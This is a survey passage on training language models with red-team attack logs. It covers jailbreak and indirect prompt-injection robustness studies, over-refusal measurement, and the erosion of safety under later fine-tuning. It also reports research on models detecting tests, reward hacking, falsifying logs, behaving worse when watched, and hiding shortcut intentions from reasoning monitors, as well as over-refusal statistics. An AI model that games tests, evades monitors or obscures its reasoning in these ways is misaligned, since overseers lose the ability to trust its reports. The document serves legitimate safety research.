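Some defenses may not need attack data. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another. When the harmful training examples were all plain requests without jailbreaks, the model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding two families of jailbreaks to the training data raised the average only to 96.6%. Both versions also refused about 10% of the harmless prompts in an over-refusal test.

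In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the variety of attacks matters. They trained an attacker with reinforcement learning and gave it no example jailbreaks, so it had to find its own ways to reword harmful requests. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rewordings that worked, first with reinforcement learning and then with supervised fine-tuning.

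The researchers tested the model on five attack methods that it had not trained on. They scored each answer from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing harmful answer. The table shows how training changed the average score on prompts from two public datasets:

| Attack method | BeaverTails | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, which mutates and selects prompts | −51% | −75% |
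| TAP, which searches through many rewrites | −46% | −54% |
| PAP, which uses persuasion | −49% | −54% |
| PAIR, which revises a prompt after each answer | −28% | −20% |
| Translation into less common languages | −13% | +188% |

The large increase for translation started from a very low score, 0.040, and reached 0.115. Across all ten results, the average score fell by 43.2%.

Markasserithodi and colleagues then repeated the training with stored PAIR attacks in place of the generated ones and changed nothing else. The average score fell by only 28.6%. The model became much better at resisting PAIR but improved far less against AutoDAN, TAP and PAP. This is good evidence that a log dominated by one family of attacks gives narrow protection. But they didn't train a model on stored attacks from several families, so the experiment doesn't show how well a varied log would have done.

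The study also shows that stored attacks can be a misleading test. After training on the generated attacks, the model resisted every stored PAIR attack in JailbreakBench's standard test. When PAIR could revise its prompts against the model, the model refused only 11% of them, the same share as before training. Its score against the revised prompts improved only because its harmful answers became less specific and convincing.

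### The Gemini study

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's experience with a production model when the setting changes and the attacker adapts. The attacks are hidden in the emails and calendar entries that Gemini reads for a user. The injected text is meant to make Gemini send private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker.

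The researchers generated varied conversations in which Gemini used tools and had access to invented private data. They ran three automated attack methods, TAP, Actor Critic and Beam Search, and used the results to generate thousands of successful injections. They then added a warning against revealing private information and kept the answers that resisted the attack. A classifier checked that these answers did what the user had asked and ignored the injected instructions. Google used the resulting examples for supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 2.5, and also used reinforcement learning, which didn't need prepared answers.

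The researchers first tried 1,799 stored prompts containing injections they had optimized against Gemini 2.0. These prompts involved five tools that were not in the training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5.

They then let the three attack methods adapt to Gemini 2.5. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Each figure below is the share of test conversations in which a method's best injection worked:

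| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%, but a real attacker would choose the best method, which still succeeded 94.6% of the time with the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

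The training also didn't increase the number of queries needed to develop the best attack. TAP needed 4,320 queries to find its best calendar injection against Gemini 2.0 and only 2,160 against Gemini 2.5. But the number Actor Critic needed to find its best email injection rose from 540 to 1,560. The researchers had estimated that a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

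These figures don't isolate the effect of the training, because the two Gemini versions differ in other ways. The researchers think Gemini 2.5's greater capability may have made it easier to attack in natural language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow injected ones better. The same three methods had also helped create the training data, so the study tested new tools but no new techniques.

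A safeguard outside the model made a larger difference in the calendar test. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt reduced TAP's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, TAP had succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0, which lacked the new training.

Adaptive attacks don't always find the worst failures. In an earlier comparison of eight defenses for Gemini 2.0, each tested with three attack methods, the fixed version of the attack did better than the adaptive one in 8 of 24 cases, so a developer needs both kinds of test.

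### What the model learns from narrow attack data

An injection can also have a new goal. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LocalAlign* that an existing defense, Meta-SecAlign, trains on a limited set of handwritten attacks whose goals often have little to do with the user's task. In one example, the user asks whether a forecast is sunny (the right answer is "True"), and the injected text asks for a multiplication whose answer is 98. A real attacker is more likely to want a plausible wrong answer, such as a recommendation for a different product.

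Gong and colleagues therefore had a language model generate injections that lead to answers close to the right one, such as "False" in the forecast example. During training, they gave the closest answers the most weight. On Qasper, which was not in the training data, attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 7% against the new defense. With adaptive versions of the attacks, the rates were 56% and 9%. The developer of an email agent could likewise rewrite a crude injection from a log so that it asks for something more believable.

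Narrow training data can teach a model to react to superficial cues. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. Before defensive training, Llama-3 refused the second question 4% of the time. After training with StruQ, a defense that uses examples of prompt injections, it refused the second question 90% of the time and the first only 6%. In such training data, the attack often comes late in the prompt, and the model seems to have learned to refuse whatever comes last. The experiment used only harmless prompts, but a model that relies on this cue would probably also be more vulnerable to attacks placed elsewhere.

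### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Researchers ran into the same problem before ChatGPT existed. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022), the AI safety organization Redwood Research tried to make one type of failure extremely rare. A language model continued short story excerpts by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. These harmless fictional injuries stood in for failures that a developer could not allow even once.

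The researchers trained the classifier on ordinary story excerpts and then on three kinds of attack. Contractors first wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier missed, and GPT-3 then paraphrased them. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score.

With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes after all three rounds. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. On a separate set of ordinary story excerpts, however, the original and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injuries. That test left little room for improvement, partly because the researchers had set the classifier so strictly that it also blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations.

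A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* was more negative. The training had not reduced the rate of failures in random samples, and the classifier still missed extreme cases. After about 40 minutes of work, one researcher produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury. The post says the tone of the team's first announcement had been too positive.

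The team suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to recognize signs of the contractors' attacks. Many contractors had found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly, and the researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool. They thought frequent retraining on small batches would have forced contractors to find new tactics. They also wanted to train on more extreme failures, because most of the contractors' examples were borderline. The classifier was small and didn't even fit its adversarial examples well, so the project is weaker evidence of what a larger model could learn.

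### Endless patching or a higher cost for attackers

The pessimistic reading of this evidence is that training on logs is endless patching, because attackers switch to something else once the developer fixes the attacks in the log. The model trained only on PAIR attacks fits this reading, as does Gemini's failure with the calendar tool. So does the *SEAS* experiment, in which the newest attacker still succeeded 74% of the time after three rounds of training.

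The optimistic reading is that training can be useful even if the model doesn't resist every attack. If the developer responds quickly and trains on varied attacks, each new attack takes more work to find and stops working sooner. Redwood's contractors needed twice as long to find an attack, and in *CHASE* the average harm score on attack methods outside the training data fell by 76% after three rounds, compared with 43.2% after one.

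*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for both. The attacker started with strategies that GPT-4o had extracted from ten research papers on jailbreaks, and the defender was a model that was already well protected. In each of two rounds, the attacker learned to beat the current defender, and the defender then trained to refuse the successful attacks.

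The attacker switched techniques. Fiction and role-play made up about a quarter of its successful strategies in the first round but less than 5% in the second, when neutral technical language and hypothetical questions became the most common. But with eight tries at each harmful request, it got an answer to 73% of them before the defender's first training and only 4% afterwards. It adapted and reached 9%, and the defender's second training reduced this to 7%. Its success rate against another protected model, which took no part in the training, rose from 39% to 60%, so the attacker had not become weaker.

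The results on five attack methods outside this process are less convincing. The average success rate fell from 20.75% to 7.85%, but nearly all of the drop came from one method, whose rate fell from 100% to 38%. The 100% was measured with a simple scoring rule. When a language model judged those attacks instead, the original defender had already resisted most of them. ARES's second round is also weak evidence about new techniques because it reused the first round's attack method.

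Responding faster to new attacks reduces the share of time in which a working attack exists. Suppose attackers need 30 days after each fix to find another technique that works. If the developer takes 60 days to notice the technique, label examples, and retrain and release the model, a working attack exists for 60 of every 90 days, or 67% of the time. With a response time of three days, the share falls to 9%. If more varied training also doubles the time attackers need, the share falls to 5%. Developers can usually update a filter faster than a large model, so they may have to rely on a filter while they retrain the model.

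Peng and colleagues note that how much this helps also depends on what the attacker wants. A phishing operation that needs thousands of different emails loses a lot if its technique stops working after three days. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one answer, and three days is enough time to get it.

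## Over-refusal and lost skills

Each round of training on attacks also affects users who aren't attackers. In the running example, the bank's security trainer is likely to notice first. Fine-tuning can also weaken unrelated skills, and later fine-tuning on ordinary tasks can undo the safety training.

### Why attacks alone teach a shortcut

Suppose every role-play prompt in the training set asks for something harmful, and every training answer declines. A model could fit this data equally well by learning to decline harmful requests or by learning to decline all role-play. The second rule is probably easier to learn, because a role-play is usually obvious from the opening words, while the harm may depend on the whole request.

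The training set needs harmless role-plays with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to decline all role-play. Ordinary harmless prompts don't prevent this. A request for a cake recipe contains no role-play, so a model that declines only harmful requests and a model that declines all role-play would both provide the recipe. Plain harmful requests don't prevent it either, because the model can learn to decline both role-play and anything openly harmful.

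A single word can cause the same problem. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a program.

Models can overuse other habits too. The company Reflection trained its open model Beam partly on tasks that required asking the user for missing information. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. Reflection fixed this by reducing the reward for answers with needless questions, and it penalized unwarranted refusals in the same way.

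### Self-Mined Hardness

Gupta and colleagues measured how strong the shortcut is on the 2,388 prompts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered safely only some of the time. They ranked the prompts' difficulty by harmful rate, the share of a prompt's 64 answers that at least two of three judges labeled harmful. About 52% of the prompts had a harmful rate below 10%, and only 5% had a rate of 80% or more. The "hardest half" therefore includes prompts with only about six harmful answers in 64.

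The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on the hardest half and another on a random half. As a control, they trained a third copy on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, paired with the model's own answers. They then repeated the first two runs with a benign lookalike after every attack. These lookalikes were long role-plays and hypothetical scenarios that asked for something harmless.

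| Training data | Attacks that succeed | Benign lookalikes refused | Ordinary harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts (control) | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half and lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

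Training on attacks alone made the model refuse about a third of ordinary harmless prompts and most lookalikes. The control shows that fine-tuning of any kind explains only about 10 points of the 61-point rise in refused lookalikes, and the attacks caused the rest.

Adding lookalikes removed much of the damage but also some of the protection. On a second set of attacks, almost none of the improvement remained. The original model failed 3.2% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the model trained on the hardest half with lookalikes and 4.4% for the one trained on the random half with lookalikes.

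Whether the extra protection justifies the added refusals depends on the harm. Suppose a model receives 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign lookalikes. Training on the hardest half without lookalikes prevents 30 more harmful answers than training with them, but causes 348 more needless refusals, or about 12 per harmful answer prevented. With lookalikes in both mixes, choosing the hardest half over a random half causes about seven needless refusals per harmful answer prevented. A developer might accept that for weapons instructions, but probably not for rude jokes. Lookalikes probably outnumber attacks in ordinary traffic, which would mean more needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented.

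Gupta and colleagues suggest that the hardest prompts push the model toward blanket refusal, while a mix that includes easier ones teaches it finer distinctions. They didn't test this explanation. Their smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, did worse. It refused 14% of lookalikes at first, 90% after training on the hardest half, and still 66% with lookalikes in the mix. Both models belong to the same family, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other families.

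### Writing and judging benign lookalikes

An attack log already contains some harmless requests that look like attacks, because automated checks flag them by mistake. To identify them, the developer needs a verdict on the request as well as the answer.

A developer can also write lookalikes by keeping the framing of an attack and replacing what it asks for, as A3 does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, automated a more elaborate version:

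1. A language model extracts people, places, objects and concepts from harmful prompts.
2. A second model uses them to write a prompt that sounds dangerous but is harmless.
3. A third model judges whether the prompt is really unsafe, and its comments help the writer improve the next draft.
4. Several other models answer the prompt, which stays in the set only if at least one of them refuses.
5. A final model confirms that the prompt is harmless.

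This produced about 15,000 training prompts. Human annotators also checked that each prompt in a separate test of 1,100 sounded sensitive but had a safe answer.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) starts from a list of 18 types of harmless prompt that look harmful, including words with two meanings, definitions, fictional characters and professional settings. A safety classifier removes any prompt that is harmful. A second check keeps only prompts for which the model in training produced a verified helpful answer.

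The second check discards the harmless prompts that the model refuses most consistently. The work of Gupta and colleagues has the same drawback, because they kept a lookalike only if the model answered it at least once in four tries. The model refused 17.5% of the time overall. If every prompt were equally likely to be refused, only about 0.1% would be refused all four times, but about 9% were. A developer could keep these prompts by getting the answers from a person, another model, or the same model instructed not to refuse.

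The answers in *FalseReject* describe the harmless and the risky readings of a question, respond to the harmless one in detail and explain the concern about the other, much like safe-completions. Zhang and colleagues added 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 general ones and fine-tuned several models that had only been pre-trained. With Llama-3-8B, the share of harmless prompts that got at least a partly helpful answer rose from 57% to 99% on their own test and from 45% to 65% on OR-Bench-Hard, an outside test. The outside result is probably the better guide, because the *FalseReject* test comes from the same generator as the training prompts and its scoring accepts the kind of partial answer that the training teaches.

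In another run, the general examples were reasoning problems that had little to do with safety, and Llama-3-8B responded safely to only 17% of the harmful requests in one test. Adding the *FalseReject* examples raised this to 100%, although their prompts were meant to be harmless. The model seems to have learned from the parts of the answers that explain what would be unsafe. Lookalikes with careful answers can therefore improve safety as well as helpfulness.

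Reinforcement learning can use lookalikes too. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scores answers to harmless prompts with the average of two rewards, one from a reward model for helpfulness and one from a language model that checks whether the answer is a refusal.

### Measuring over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early test of over-refusal. It has 250 safe questions of ten types, such as how to gut a fish or how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft. It also has 200 unsafe questions, made by slightly editing the safe ones, so that a model can't do well by answering everything.

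Llama 2, Meta's open chat model, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it warned about illegal drugs. Full refusals fell to 14% without Meta's recommended system prompt, which stressed safety and which Meta removed after criticism from the researchers and others. Mistral-7B-Instruct fully refused less than 1% of the safe questions but fully complied with 64% of the unsafe ones.

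Röttger and colleagues blame over-refusal on oversensitivity to particular words. They suspect that words such as "killing" appeared mostly in harmful contexts in Llama 2's safety training, but they couldn't check because the data wasn't public. They also accept that some over-refusal may be worthwhile, because refusing harmful instructions even when they are for a novel, for example, blocks an easy jailbreak.

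Such a test can quickly become too easy. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) found that Llama-3-8B refused only 4.8% of the safe questions in *XSTest* but 72.4% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. Part of this gap exists because OR-Bench-Hard's makers chose prompts that models tended to refuse.

The difference persists in newer models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran the tests on six models in August 2026 and counted a refusal only when two judge models agreed:

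| Model | *XSTest* | OR-Bench-Hard | *FalseReject* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

These figures leave out prompts that a separate filter blocked. On OR-Bench-Hard, Anthropic's filter stopped another 17.4% of prompts to Opus 5, almost three times as many as the model itself refused. A user gets no answer either way, but retraining the model would fix only the model's own refusals.

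Jordan also took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused to provide usable material, such as instructions or code, and asked for an explanation of the same topic instead. In 263 of them, the model answered every time. This suggests that current models' refusals depend less on alarming words than Llama 2's did, and more on what the user could do with the answer.

How an evaluator counts refusals also changes the results. Across all of Jordan's prompts, a search for common refusal phrases at the start of an answer put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with such a phrase and then answers. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* uses a judge with five grades, ranging from a direct answer to a response that scolds the user or refuses even safe related requests.

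A low refusal rate also doesn't prove good judgement. *RefusalBench* (2026) argues that ranking models by refusal rate is misleading for biological research. In addition to its 141 main prompts, it includes a separate set of 15 that a model should refuse. Without those 15, a model that answers everything would look perfect.

### How much safety data to use

Published shares of safety data vary widely. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the fine-tuning set used to train Beam's safety and conversational behavior. They included direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Reflection built the set in rounds, each time training a model, looking for prompts that led to harmful answers or needless refusals, and adding them to the data for the next round. In Reflection's own conversational test, the finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests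 and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

Zhang and colleagues used about 10%, all of it lookalikes. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, tested much higher shares on a small Brazilian Portuguese model. After general fine-tuning, they gave it a separate round of safety training and varied the share of ordinary data in that round from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal didn't change steadily with the share, and they found the turning point at 40–50%, where at least half of the mix was still safety data.

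These percentages are hard to compare because the training sets had different purposes. Beam's 1.6% is a share of a broad training set that was also used to teach the model many other things. In the Brazilian model's safety round, the ordinary data was mainly there to preserve what the model already knew. The number of examples also matters, since 1.6% of a million examples is 16,000, more than ten times as many as Zhang and colleagues used at 10%.

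A single percentage also doesn't show how much of the safety data consists of lookalikes. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral-7B with a fixed number of safety examples but raised the share of lookalikes among them from 30% to 50%. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 to 15 points, and harmful answers rose by 1 to 6 points. A developer therefore has to try several mixes and measure both kinds of error, as A3's training agent does automatically.

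### How later training erodes safety

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a model again after its safety training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado studied what this does to Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained each model on three tasks unrelated to safety (writing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions), one after another, in all six possible orders.

The researchers used low-rank adapters. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter adds two thin matrices, 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096. Together these have about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% of the roughly 16.8 million in the original matrix. The researchers merged each adapter into the model before starting the next task.

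Even these small changes weakened safety in every order. On direct harmful requests, the average share of harmful answers rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. The order made a large difference. Llama's rate after the science questions was 10.4% when they came first but averaged 47.7% when they came last.

A common remedy is replay, which means mixing some old examples into the new training data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 examples to the 5,000 for each task. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were benign lookalikes with helpful answers. The training loss was

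L = L(task) + β·L(replay) + α·D.

- L(task) is the usual loss on the new task.
- L(replay) is the same kind of loss on the stored safety answers, which the model learns to reproduce.
- D is the average squared difference between the model's raw scores for each possible next token and those of the original model, measured on the replay examples.
- α and β are switches, each set to 0 or 1.

Setting β to 1 teaches the model the stored answers. Setting α to 1 keeps it close to its old behavior, a method called distillation. The table gives averages over three of the six orders, with over-refusal measured on OR-Bench-Hard:

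| Later training | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: lookalikes refused | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With stored answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on the new tasks alone made both models refuse fewer requests, both harmful ones and harmless lookalikes. Llama had refused far too many of the lookalikes, so a customer might even think it had improved until it complied with a harmful request.

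Training on the stored answers nearly eliminated harmful answers to these requests, but Mistral then refused about two-thirds of the lookalikes. This looks like the same shortcut, since only 30% of the replay examples were lookalikes. Distillation avoided most of the extra refusals but also preserved the original model's faults, so Mistral still gave harmful answers almost half the time. Distillation makes sense only if the developer is satisfied with how the model behaved before the new training.

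Scores on the new tasks barely differed across the four kinds of training. Mistral's final code score, for example, ranged from 53.2 to 54.1. A customer who tested only the new skill would not notice the harmful answers or the needless refusals.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried SafeLoRA, which needs no replay examples. It compares the model's weights before and after instruction and safety training to find the directions in which they moved, then restricts some of each adapter's changes to those directions. On Llama, it reduced harmful answers from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised refusals of lookalikes from 11.1% to 43.7%. On Mistral, the same setting didn't reduce harmful answers.

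These results come from direct requests to models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with automated judges scoring the answers. They don't show how well replay preserves resistance to jailbreaks. To preserve that resistance, a developer would need to replay jailbreaks from the log, paired with stored answers that follow the current rules.

Large developers have other ways to protect both safety and ordinary skills. Reflection trained one version of Beam for reasoning and work with tools, and another for safety and conversation. A third model then learned from one or the other, depending on the kind of task. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) introduces safety data earlier, in a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. The resulting models still had low attack success rates after fine-tuning on general data with no safety examples. This supports the suggestion from the A3 experiments to include safety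 data before the model is finished.

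## Tests and checkers after they have been trained against

After training on the phishing record, the model will probably decline the role-play prompt. This is weak evidence of how it handles other prompts, because the developer trained it to decline this one. It might still write phishing emails for other fictional characters. The automated check that gave the original email 0.83 also becomes less informative if the developer has used its scores as a reward, because the model has then been trained to write answers that the check accepts, which can include harmful answers that it misses.

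### How test cases get into training

The simplest leak is a test prompt copied into the training set. A search for word sequences that appear in both sets will find the copy, but it won't find a translation, a thorough paraphrase, or the same role-play script with a fake invoice instead of an email.

Other leaks are indirect. A developer may keep the phishing prompt out of the assistant's training data but use the record to train the reward model, so the assistant still learns from the verdict. A published description of a test can also enter the next model's pre-training data. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this in their fine-tuning experiments by using models that Anthropic had pre-trained before it published the blackmail scenario.

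Suppose a share c of the test prompts have close relatives in the training set. If the model never fails on those and fails on the rest at a rate f, the measured failure rate is

(1 − c)·f.

If c is 60% and f is 20%, the developer would measure 8%. Scoring the two groups of prompts separately would reveal the problem, but only if the developer knows which prompts have related prompts in the training data.

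A test also loses value when a developer uses it to choose between models, even if none of its prompts enter training. Suppose 30 training runs produce 30 models, each with a true failure rate of 10%. On a test of 100 prompts, the best-scoring model will typically fail on only about four, by chance. A developer who picks that model and reports 4% has understated its failure rate by more than half. The developer can avoid this by measuring the chosen model on a second test that plays no part in the choice, like the final test in A3.

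### Models that recognize a test

A model can also do well on an unseen prompt because it recognizes the situation as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarizes a December report by the news site The Decoder. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

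The trend isn't uniform, though. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. These percentages include only what a model writes down, so the newer model may have recognized fewer tests, or it may have recognized just as many and mentioned it less often.

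If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, the formula above applies again, with c as the share of tests it recognizes. Some evidence fits this pattern. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%.

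Fable 5.2 also cheated only about 10% of the time on a wider set of such tests, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. But on an ordinary programming task with flawed grading, it exploited the flaws. The post tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 and stands out as more honest mainly in tests designed to tempt it. That conclusion is based on a few days of work and one ordinary task.

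Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in OpenAI's tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

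Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling them only that it was a test made no significant difference. Telling them its true purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a false purpose lowered it. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may carry on despite a warning that would have stopped it in real use.

A team at Google DeepMind also found that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when its reasoning described a scenario as contrived. It tended to treat such a scenario as a hacking puzzle or a simulation without consequences. Developers therefore can't correct a test score by assuming that a model always behaves better when it recognizes that a scenario is contrived.

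### Does training on failed tests cause this?

Models can learn to recognize tests without training on them. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed OpenAI's o3 through reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its abilities and included no alignment scenarios. During this training, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On ability tests, the share stayed at zero.

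Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone outside the scenario's story might be grading or monitoring it. Metagaming became more common on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the increase, because in one scenario metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. They suspect that thinking about the grader helps a model earn rewards in many kinds of training.

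The training that followed had mixed effects. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another, where the model learns that a high score will block its release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model in the first scenario learned to keep honest logs for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

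Training can nevertheless make a model behave differently in tests than elsewhere. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a controlled experiment with harmful and harmless prompts written in different styles. The models learned to behave safely in test situations and unsafely in realistic ones. Because the researchers built the link between style and behavior into the training themselves, the experiment is evidence that such a link can cause the difference, but it doesn't show how often ordinary safety datasets contain one by accident.

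Safety data assembled from a red-team log could easily contain a cue that marks prompts as tests. If nearly all the prompts come from the same few testers, a model can learn to be careful with prompts in their style. Anthropic found that training on scenarios close to its blackmail test improved the test score but not the results of broader audits. This is consistent with a model that learned to recognize the test, but also with one that learned a narrow lesson without recognizing anything as a test.

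Schoen and Nitishinskaya raise a further concern about developers who catch failures in real use, turn them into tests and then work to eliminate them. A model can pass those tests by no longer misbehaving, or by misbehaving only where it expects not to be monitored. Repeating the cycle could favor models that reason about monitoring. This effect has not yet been measured. A direct experiment would train two copies of a model, only one of them on the tests it had failed, and compare how often each copy recognizes new tests as tests and how it behaves when it does.

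### What happens to a check that supplies the reward

A check can lose much of its value even if the model learns nothing about tests. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 violations in a month and the check catches 900 of them. The developer then uses the check as a reward, and training removes nine-tenths of the violations the check catches.

| | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 900 | 100 | 90% |
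| After, if the missed kinds stay as common | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| After, if the missed kinds become three times as common | 90 | 300 | 23% |

The check shows a 90% drop in violations in both cases, but the true reduction is 81% in the first and 61% in the second. The first case assumes only that training removes what the check penalizes, so the check is almost certain to lose some accuracy. The second could happen if answers with violations the check misses are also more helpful and so earn higher rewards.

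In *MART*, Meta's experiment with a trained attacker, the reward model that had selected the training answers measured a much larger reduction in violations than human reviewers did. The two measurements started from different violation rates, so the gap isn't a precise estimate of the reward model's error.

### Penalties on written reasoning

The risk is greatest when the check reads the model's reasoning, because a model can change what it writes there without changing what it does. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenAI models that earned the reward on programming tasks without doing the work properly. A monitor model that read their reasoning could catch far more of this than one that saw only actions and answers, even when it was weaker than the model it monitored. But with enough training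 against such a monitor, the models learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions.

*The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025) turned this into a rule that developers should train only on the final output, and never on the reasoning or the tools for analyzing it.

A penalty for shortcuts can train a model to take them without discussing them. Suppose a shortcut adds 1 point to the reward, detection subtracts 2, and the grader detects 90% of the shortcuts that the model discusses but only 20% of those it doesn't. A discussed shortcut changes the reward by 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 on average, and an undiscussed one by 1 − 0.4 = +0.6, so training favors undiscussed shortcuts over honest work. A penalty of more than 5 would make both kinds lower the reward on average, but each false alarm would then take more than 5 points from honest work.

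#### The Gemini run

Google has measured what such a penalty can do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the course of training.
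- Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A developer who watched only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned fell only from 888 to about 801. The 61% drop in telltale words therefore probably overstates the decline in open discussion, because the model seems to have used fewer of them even when it still mentioned what it was doing.

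Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, though it doesn't show why shortcuts themselves became more common.

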